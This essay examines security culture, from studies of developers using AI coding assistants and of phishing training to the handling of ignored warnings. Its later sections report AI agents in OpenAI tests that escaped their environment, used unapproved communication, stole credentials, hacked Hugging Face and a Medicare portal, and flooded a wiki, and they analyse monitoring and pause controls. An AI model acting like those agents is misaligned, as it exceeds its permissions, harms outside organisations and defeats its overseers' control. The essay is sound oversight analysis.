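An engineer at the billing lab copied an older program's permissions to an agent, which gave the agent the right to delete customer records. Developers make dozens of small choices like this every week, and no review team or on-call specialist looks at most of them. Whether the choices are safe depends on what developers know, what they remember to ask for and which option is easiest.

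### What developers know and what they do

Boenisch and colleagues interviewed machine-learning practitioners and found that some knew none of the common attacks. Appel attributes this partly to how little universities taught the subject. The interviews took place before AI coding assistants became widespread, so they can't show how developers work now.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant. Each session began with questions about security, so the engineers had just been thinking about it. They then chose a task, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, whose instructions did not mention security. By the paper's main count, all 14 left security out of their first prompt, though one passage puts the number at 12.

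Only two engineers caught security problems that were not pointed out in the task. One saw that the assistant's code for updating a user profile took the user's ID from the incoming request instead of the login session. Anyone could send another user's ID and rewrite that person's profile. The same flaw in the kitchenware retailer's address-change feature could let a thief redirect parcels. The other engineer finished his task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned attacks that overload a server with requests, which he had not considered.

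Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with deadlines. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group working without AI. The engineers had at most five years' experience, and one said he would not accept the same code in his job. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers now have much stronger models, which may add some protections without a prompt to do so.

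For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues paid 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build a small web application with user accounts, and told all of them to pay attention to security. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version and, for comparison, a third worked without AI. Each working submission scored one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

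| Group | Average score out of 5 | Stored passwords insecurely | Open to cross-site request forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.81 | 40% | 96% |
| Free Gemini | 2.07 | 17% | 93% |
| Paid Gemini | 2.26 | 20% | 96% |

The differences in average score were small enough to be due to chance. More experienced programmers did somewhat better, but people who reported security experience, which included having taken a course, did not. The low scores are more worrying than the differences between groups, because even developers who were told directly to think about security avoided only about two of the five flaws on average.

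Developers also differ in whether they worry about attacks on the models themselves. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about such attacks was significantly associated with an education or job in security, but not with one in machine learning. That contrast is weak evidence because the sample was small and the two p-values were close. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. It was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The survey is a reason for a company to ask its own engineers what they know before buying them a course.

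### Leaders' time and budget

Developers know that it takes a chief executive little effort to announce that security comes first. They learn more from what their manager does when the team has time for a security fix or a feature, but not both. If the manager delays the feature, developers see that the priority applies in practice.

A company can make this routine by reserving part of each team's time for security work. For 20 developers, a tenth of their time costs two full salaries, and features arrive later. Some of the obstacles developers face do take time and money to remove. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025) reports interviews with 19 experts at 12 companies, who mainly described high complexity, low awareness and unsuitable processes. A shortage of skilled staff made all three worse.

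Attention from senior management does not necessarily bring money for training. According to Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, board-level engagement at large British businesses rose from 27% to 31% after a long decline, but greater awareness had not changed behaviour significantly and investment in staff training had barely increased. One of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed complained that many executives push AI tools without understanding their vulnerabilities.

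Time reserved for security work is usually lost one launch at a time. A manager takes two days of it to meet a deadline, nothing bad happens, and the next manager takes four. A company can slow this loss by requiring whoever takes the time to sign for it, as Maria Lind signed for the refund risk.

### Secure defaults that are also the easiest route

A secure default protects people even when they are not thinking about security. Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues watched were not thinking about it when they wrote their first prompt. The results of Jost and colleagues suggest how much a default could help. Over nine in ten submissions in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Participants used Flask, a web framework that leaves developers to add protection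 against this attack. Django, another web framework, turns this protection on in every new project.

A company could give its developers a Flask template with the protection already built in. That would probably prevent most of these failures without requiring them to learn what the attack is, although Jost and colleagues did not test this.

The default also has to be the quickest way to do the work. If the company's template sets up login, logging and a credential with limited permissions in ten minutes, and doing it by hand takes a day, developers will use the template even if they have no interest in security. Blocking tools is less reliable. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* gives the example of a security team that blocks an outside tool staff depend on before providing an alternative. Some staff will find a way round the block, and the security team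 will then know less about what they use than before.

Somebody has to maintain the templates and repair older systems that break when the defaults change. Exceptions also weaken the defaults over time, even if most were reasonable when granted. A company that allows one exception a week and never withdraws any has 52 after a year. If each expires after 90 days, the number in force levels off at about 13.

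### Training, general and role-specific

Most security training teaches everyone the same thing, often how to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the hospital system sent simulated phishing emails with ten different lures to 19,789 employees. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either generic or about the email they had just fallen for.

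On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction that Ho and colleagues put at 9.5%. The subject of the email affected how often people clicked far more than training did.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
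| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

An effect of that size does little to protect an organisation that one click can harm. Suppose an attacker emails 20 engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each engineer's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 82%.

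The effect was small partly because few people did the training. Over half of the sessions on the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who started one without finishing, but people who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's mandatory annual course showed no benefit. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before, though this comparison was not randomized.

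*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm. Click rates were 7% for easy lures and 15% for hard ones. According to Ho and colleagues, the earlier experiment in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training did no better than emails warning of consequences for the next failure. Phishing training may be useful only as a reminder.

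These are good reasons to spend less on the usual phishing courses. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. A hardware security key is a safer second factor than a one-time code because it works only with the genuine site, and a deceived engineer has no code to give away.

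The trials are much weaker evidence about training in general. They measured whether employees clicked links in emails, and most of those employees had spent only a few seconds on a training page they had not asked for. A developer who spends an afternoon finding and fixing flaws in the team's own code is learning a different skill under different conditions, so the phishing results are not evidence for or against that kind of training.

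The direct evidence on role-specific training is weak too. Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University try two hacking puzzles. In the harder one, they had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading data until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. But all 15 were security or hacking-contest enthusiasts, and the study didn't test whether they got better at protecting a real model.

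A company could run a better test of its security training by training half of its teams, giving every developer the same flawed code to review three months later, and counting how many flaws each half finds. The delay matters because knowledge fades. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. A half-day course for 20 developers takes ten working days of their time, so a company might get more from a 20-minute monthly exercise based on the last flaw found in its own code. Developers who use AI assistants could practice writing a first prompt for a new function that states who may use it, what input it should reject and which data it must not reveal.

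### Security champions

A security champion is a member of a development team who also links it to the security specialists. The champion can hear about a risky idea over lunch, weeks before any formal review, and colleagues can ask the champion questions without filing a request. The arrangement appeals to companies that can't hire enough specialists. The experts Mattukat and colleagues interviewed also described this shortage.

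There is little good evidence that security champions reduce flaws. Companies that appoint them often spend more on security in other ways, so comparing these companies with others cannot isolate the champions' effect. A large company could measure that effect by appointing champions in a random half of its teams and comparing how many serious flaws from each half reach customers over the following year.

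Champions take more staff time than they seem to. A company with 25 teams that gives each team's champion four hours a week uses 100 hours a week, equal to two and a half full-time jobs. Champions won't have those four hours unless managers take other work away. They also leave or change teams, and colleagues sometimes decide that security is now the champion's job and stop thinking about it. Rotating the role each year spreads the knowledge, but the team has to start again with a beginner. The retailer has only two engineers, so it would do better to have its specialist sit with them one morning a week.

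### Pay and promotion criteria

Developers at most companies earn praise for features that customers can see. Preventing a theft produces nothing visible, so a company that wants developers to work on prevention may have to reward that work directly.

Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tried this with 84 software engineering students in 14 teams, who each built a multiplayer game over a semester. All the students could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise their final mark by one grade. Six teams earned the bonus for general code quality. The other eight earned it for improving their results on three automatic security scanners, with up to ten points in each of two rounds:

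bonus = 10 × (1 − new issue density ÷ old issue density)

The bonus cannot fall below zero. Issue density is the number of problems the scanners flag per line of code. The median density was 50 problems per 1,000 lines in the teams rewarded for security and 80 in the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). Both groups had received the same scan reports, so information alone does not explain the difference.

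The experiment shows that a modest reward can change what a scanner measures. It is weaker evidence that the software became safer, partly because teams can satisfy the formula without fixing anything. A team with 40 flagged problems in 1,000 lines could halve its density and earn five points by adding 1,000 harmless lines. Rass and colleagues argue that inflated code does not explain their result, but their model implies that by the end the teams rewarded for security had about 50% more server code and about 79% more app code than the others. Deliberate padding seems unlikely, because those teams were also larger (6.5 students on average against 5.3) and did not know the exact formula. The extra code could still account for part of the lower density.

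Under the formula, a team that writes careless code in the first round and then cleans it up also earns more than one that was careful throughout. Professional developers whose salaries depended on such a measure for years would discover this sooner than students in one semester.

Promotion criteria are harder to game when a manager judges candidates on specific examples, such as a flaw the candidate found in a colleague's design or a launch the candidate rightly delayed. This takes managers time and lets their biases affect the decision. Paying teams for reporting few incidents is the worst option, because the easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop reporting them.

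### Rules for AI agents that write code

Some developers have already set their own rules. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues took away his agent's permission to change files after it kept making edits he had not intended. Another wrote a file of standing instructions before starting the task. A third was alarmed to discover that the agent could run scripts on his computer. None of them was following company guidance, so a new colleague might have had no protection.

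A company can turn these habits into shared rules:

- The agent works on a copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes.
- It has no access to live customer data or to credentials for running systems.
- Its standing instructions tell it to check who may use each new function and to reject unexpected input.
- After each task, a fresh session looks for security problems that the first one missed.
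- A person reviews every change to login, payments or permissions line by line.

Software can enforce the first two whatever the model does, just as the payment system enforces the retailer's refund limits. The standing instructions are only a request, which the model may overlook or an outsider may override.

Bappy and colleagues found such strategies effective where engineers used them, but only one of the 14 engineers tried the follow-up question about security. They also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure AI suggestions. The main drawback is the time review takes. If agents produce 30 sensitive changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read, a skilled person will spend five hours a day reading them, and that time will grow as agents get faster.

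Under that pressure, reviewers start approving changes they have only skimmed. The company can check for this by planting a few known flaws each month and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as the retailer's support desk tests its staff with false requests. The instruction file also gets worse over time, because people add a line after every mistake and nobody removes any. Someone should be responsible for the file and retest it whenever the model changes.

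### Microsoft's attempt to change its culture

Microsoft has tried nearly all of these measures at once, after an unusually public security failure. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to forge the tokens that give access to email accounts. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials, and the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

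The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to an outage, and had no automatic warning when a key grew old. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. In Schein's terms, security was the stated value, but people acted on the assumption that keeping the service running mattered more.

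Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. It appointed deputy security chiefs responsible for different parts of the company and set up a central risk register. In May 2024, it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. Every employee also has a security priority that counts in performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*.

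The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the company's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That comes to about $6.2 billion if each engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is only a guess. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because the company had not halted work on its core products as it did for a security campaign in 2002. The Board had recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider putting new features second until security had improved substantially.

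The July 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures on how much work Microsoft has done and how widely its controls apply.

| Reported by July 2026 | Evidence of less harm would be |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login covers 99.97% of pairs of users and devices | Fewer accounts taken over each year |
| Microsoft removed public access from over 732,000 resources | Fewer exposed resources that intruders reached |
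| 83% of the pipelines that build its software cannot fetch packages from unapproved sources | Fewer malicious packages in finished products |
| Staff fixed over 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software | Less time in which attackers could have used each one |
| More than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training | Fewer costly mistakes by trained staff |

None of the figures in the left-hand column is a count of breaches, and the training figure is the least informative about safety. Some of the others are encouraging because they describe defaults that work whether or not an employee is paying attention. The clearest example is phishing-resistant login, which blocks the kind of deception that training barely reduced at UC San Diego Health.

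Small gaps in coverage can also be serious. Among a million pairs of users and devices, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 unprotected. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had entered its corporate email in late 2023 through a single old test account that lacked a second login factor.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearing completion and twelve with significant progress. The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, ten objectives are missing from the summary. The November 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024, but this result is hard to interpret because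 Microsoft ran the survey and also grades its staff on security.

The evidence on outcomes is mixed at best. In July 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that attackers were breaking into customers' SharePoint servers, which store shared documents, through flaws that its earlier updates had only partly fixed. One incident can't show the programme has failed, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. Microsoft could make its case much stronger by publishing, for each year since 2023, how many intrusions reached customer data, how long the intruders stayed and who noticed them first.

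### The UK culture principles

In June 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cyber security culture principles*, a more general guide for organisations that want to change their habits. It sets out six principles, which the agency condensed into a one-page diagram, *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025). The studies of developers and Microsoft's experience support some of the principles better than others.

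| Principle, in short | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Security helps the organisation reach its goals | Fairly well: templates that save developers time are a good example |
| People can report problems without fear | Untested by these studies, though paying for low incident counts would clearly violate it |
| Everyone adapts policies as new risks appear | Needed: engineers invented rules for AI agents before their employers did |
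| Social norms encourage secure behaviour | Partly: rewards changed students' scan results, but nobody measured norms |
| Leaders set an example and build trust | Mixed: in Britain, more attention from boards has not yet changed much behaviour |
| Staff help write clear, flexible rules | Plausible: engineers' own rules for agents worked, in a very small study |

The NCSC presents the principles as descriptions of a healthy culture and says that they are not a how-to guide. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the agency's post announcing them, Kate R admits that the profession is "still learning" how to change security culture. This leaves a manager with little help in choosing between, say, a new template and a network of champions. On the evidence so far, the template should come first, because it works on the day a new developer joins and the company can easily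 check who uses it.

The principles are more useful for explaining why people break a rule. In an example that Computer Weekly takes from the guidance, staff carry confidential files home on USB sticks because they feel pressure to work at weekends. Telling them to stop doesn't remove the pressure. The same may be true of a developer who pastes company code into an unapproved AI tool. If the approved tool is slower, or getting access takes three weeks, the company should fix that before writing another policy.

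## Getting warnings heard and learning from incidents

Defaults, training and reviews catch many problems, but eventually somebody will notice one that these safeguards missed. That person may be a junior tester who is only half sure, and the work may already be under way. The studies of developers could not show whether staff at AI companies feel able to report problems. OpenAI's record in 2026 provides better evidence, because journalists and the company's own investigators have documented several warnings that failed to stop the work in time.

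### Where warnings get lost

Suppose a tester at the billing lab notices that nobody reads the logs from overnight test runs. The warning has to go through a team leader, a manager and a director before it reaches the head of research, the only person who can stop the runs. If each of those three passes on 80% of warnings, only about half get through (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The warning probably also gets milder on the way, since people don't want to sound alarmist to a superior. A direct line from the tester to someone who can pause the runs would avoid all three steps.

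The tester's warning may not even reach the team leader. If the lab has no obvious place to report a safety problem, the tester will probably mention it in a group chat, where twelve colleagues read it and each assumes someone else will deal with it. A reply such as "we'll look into it" commits nobody to a date, so the question can stay open until after the launch.

Fear of reprisal keeps some people from raising warnings. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated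 to her objections. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, but the dismissal could make her former colleagues more cautious either way. The later dismissal of three safety researchers may have had the same effect, whatever the company's reasons.

### A procedure with deadlines

Every warning needs one owner. At a frontier lab, this could be a duty officer whom staff can reach by phone, by message or anonymously, and who can pause the work without asking whoever is responsible for the launch. The times below are suggestions and do not come from any standard.

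| Stage | Work is running and could harm outsiders | Other warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer acknowledges the warning | 30 minutes | 1 working day |
| Duty officer decides whether to pause the work | 2 hours; the work pauses if there is no decision | 3 working days |
| The person responsible for the work answers in writing | 2 working days | 10 working days |
| The warning goes past that person to an executive who is not judged on the launch | When a deadline passes or the reporter disagrees | The same |
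| The executive answers | 1 working day | 5 working days |
| A board member receives the file | The same day, if the reporter still objects | In a quarterly summary |

The automatic pause matters most because it stops the work if a manager doesn't respond to a warning. At many companies, work continues while a warning is unanswered, so a busy manager can reject it just by not responding.

Handling warnings this way takes less staff time than managers may fear. If a lab receives 600 warnings a year, and 540 take an hour each while 60 take two full days, it spends about 1,500 hours on them, a little less than one full-time job. Needless pauses cost more, so the lab should count them and adjust the two-hour limit if they become common. The retailer can use a much simpler version, in which the support desk leader switches the agent off, Karen Doyle answers within two working days and the chair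 of the board hears appeals.

Anyone who rejects a warning should have to explain in writing what the reporter thinks could go wrong, why the decision-maker disagrees or accepts the risk, what evidence would change the decision, and when the decision expires. "We have a release date" is not enough, because it doesn't address the risk of continuing. An executive can still write a plausible refusal and be wrong, but having to sign the sentence "I accept that we may not notice if an agent leaves its test environment" should make some people reconsider.

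OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, allows staff to report concerns anonymously and to go to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI prohibits retaliation, aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, judged the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published.

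However, those deadlines appear in the part of the policy on misconduct, such as fraud or bypassing access controls, and the part on AI safety concerns has none. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. If the right executive reads a warning and rejects it for a poor reason, the decision could still pass this check. AIWI also found no appeals process and no direct route to the board committee for staff who disagree with the outcome.

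### OpenAI's missed warnings

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about security months before the summer's break-in. The newspaper had seen emails in which the two worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the version that The Straits Times republished. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet release dates, and the employees said OpenAI added no security protocols.

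Independent researchers also said that OpenAI initially disregarded them, according to Business Standard's copy of the same report. They described finding flaws that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed computer code and users' chats. According to a machine-written summary above The Straits Times article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

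In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that lists what its staff had noticed before then and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved way to communicate, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the communication or understand its significance |
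| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
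| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began to stop the tests, and the next day they connected the alert with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

The later signals were stronger than the employees' emails because something had already gone wrong by then. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of those signals could have triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

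The break-in began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect its tests with the damage until an alert on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* blames slow notification, but faster notification rules would have saved a day at most. Acting on the June alert might have prevented the break-in.

There was another delay on 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from one of OpenAI's own stores. A duty officer following the two-hour rule would have paused the tests at 14:03, about 40 minutes before the first entry in OpenAI's timeline that mentions those secrets.

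### The investigations and the pauses

The first public statement was short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Within three days, other AI executives were asking for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately examined how the models had behaved and published their own report on 26 August.

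OpenAI paused some of its work before the investigations were complete. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. A significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

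Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause, because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, Axios reported. But Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Several labs therefore need a way for staff to stop a test that has gone wrong.

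In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in November, along with a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under its new monitoring, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, according to Help Net Security. Neither figure includes the time a person takes to decide whether to halt, which was probably a large part of the delay on 19 July. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the work when they are alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary. A deadline for that decision would make the alerts and the cutoff system much more useful.

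### Late disclosure

OpenAI was slower to tell outsiders about some other incidents. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the agents' posts did not clearly count as either.

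The Australian government had a stronger claim to be told quickly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI needs better monitoring of its agents if its staff discovered the breach only in September, or somebody responsible for notifying victims if they knew in June.

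On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and announced a procedure for future cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, have no fixed limit, so one like the Medicare breach could still take months. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation.

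Staff who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but lose the argument can appeal to senior leadership. This is better than having no appeal, but it would not have helped the two employees much, because top executives had already read their emails. A further appeal to the board's safety committee would be more useful. The procedure also covers only what OpenAI publishes, not whether it stops a test.

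Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from "a combination" of insufficient security controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. The first explanation is hard to separate from the employees' complaint about monitoring.

### Reviews before a model moves on

OpenAI has since added points at which it has to justify continuing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is to work towards safety cases, which other safety-critical industries use to argue from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

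OpenAI says that by 18 November it was requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had also extended monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools, after concluding that sandboxes alone could not contain the models.

These reviews could set a deadline for answering warnings. If reviewers had to attach every unresolved warning and its written answer to the safety case, a manager could no longer put off answering until the launch made the question irrelevant. However, staff might start saving their warnings for the review. The summer's agents caused their damage during testing, before any release review, so the duty officer has to be able to act at any time.

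### Running a post-incident review

A post-incident review is a written inquiry into what happened and what must change. It should start within a few days, while people still remember what they thought at the time, and someone who had no part in the decisions should lead it.

The reviewer first writes a timeline of when each event occurred, who knew about it and when they found out, using logs where possible. The differences between those times are often the most useful part. In OpenAI's timeline, for example, one team saw something important in late May that the leaders of the July response did not know about.

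The reviewer then looks for contributing causes by asking, for each event, whether the outcome would probably have been different without it. Most serious incidents have several causes, so a reviewer who stops at the first one, such as an engineer's mistake, will miss the reason nobody caught the mistake.

Warnings look more obvious in hindsight. To judge whether staff were careless to dismiss an alert, the reviewer needs to know how many similar alerts they saw that month. If they saw 200 and 199 were harmless, dismissing the real one was an understandable mistake, and the company should improve its alerts. If they saw only three, the decision needs more explanation.

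A few completed follow-up actions are more useful than a long list that people forget. Each action needs one named owner, a deadline and a result that someone can check. "Improve communication between teams" is too vague to check. A better action is "From 1 October, any report of an agent using the internet without permission opens an incident, and the on-call lead sees it within 30 minutes", because someone can file a false report and time the response. Somebody other than the owner should run that test about a month after the deadline and report any failure to whoever commissioned the review.

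### Blame

Many engineers think reviews should avoid blame, because the people who made the mistakes usually know most about them. If an on-call engineer expects to lose her job for letting a test continue, she may consult a lawyer before talking to the reviewer, and her colleagues will be less willing to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

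The usual objection to blameless reviews is that they excuse leaders. "The process failed" can be a fair description of a junior engineer's slip, but it can also hide an executive's decision to keep a release date. Leaders often commission the review and approve its final text. They also set the budgets and deadlines that made the mistake more likely, and a reviewer who works for them may treat these as fixed.

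A company can deal with both concerns by not punishing honest mistakes while still recording, by role, who made each important decision. The timeline should include executives' decisions on the same terms as everyone else's. Someone outside the executives' chain of command should lead the review and deliver it to the board. The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Microsoft was a good model in this respect because it criticised the company's culture and priorities without singling out an engineer for blame. Deliberate wrongdoing, such as hiding evidence, needs a separate investigation with its own rules.

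### A review of OpenAI's summer

OpenAI focused its August report on technical lessons and said it was still reviewing its processes separately. The published facts already suggest at least four contributing causes.

| Contributing cause | A change that someone could check | What OpenAI has announced |
|---|---|---|
| One team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed them | Every such sighting opens an incident that the on-call lead sees | A protocol for escalating misbehaviour that monitors or employees notice |
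| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | A written list of behaviours that always stop a test | Triggers based on severity, with a response for each level |
| Tests resumed two days after staff found that an internal service was compromised | A signature from someone who has read the whole file and can explain the cause | Clearer authority to pause work and to approve restarting it |
| Executives put the release schedule ahead of the employees' concerns | A written refusal, with an appeal to the board | Appeals to senior leadership over disclosure; reviews before wider use of a model |

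The decision to resume tests probably did the most harm. Responders knew by 5 July that an internal service was compromised. OpenAI repaired the route it knew about without understanding what its agents were doing on the service. The repairs failed, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. Another week of investigation would have delayed some test results, but it might have uncovered the May observations.

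It is harder to say what the employees' emails could have prevented, because the published accounts do not describe exactly what monitoring they wanted. The tests ran without the automatic checks that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. When OpenAI later ran those checks on some records of the incident, it found that they would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If the two employees wanted something similar, the executives turned down a measure that might have caught the agents much earlier.

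OpenAI's announced changes match the first three causes well. However, the incident response section of the August report lists no owner or completion date for any of its four planned changes. An internal version may include them. For the last cause, the company has added reviews but has not publicly explained why executives rejected the employees' concerns. Reviewers could still ask the executives, without assigning blame, what they knew, what they thought the risk was and whether anyone told them about the May observations.

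Outsiders may soon be able to check, at least in part, how OpenAI handles warnings. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes arrangements for settling disputes and for talking to employees. The assessors could pick ten warnings from the past year and trace each one from the first message to the final answer.

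### Legal protection

A company's promise not to retaliate may give staff little protection in court. AIWI warns that internal policies do not usually create enforceable rights, and that most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The law offers some protection, but how much depends on where people work and what they report.

| Rule | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
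| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers developers of frontier models, and protects only some staff who warn of lawful dangers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force through national laws | Protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields |
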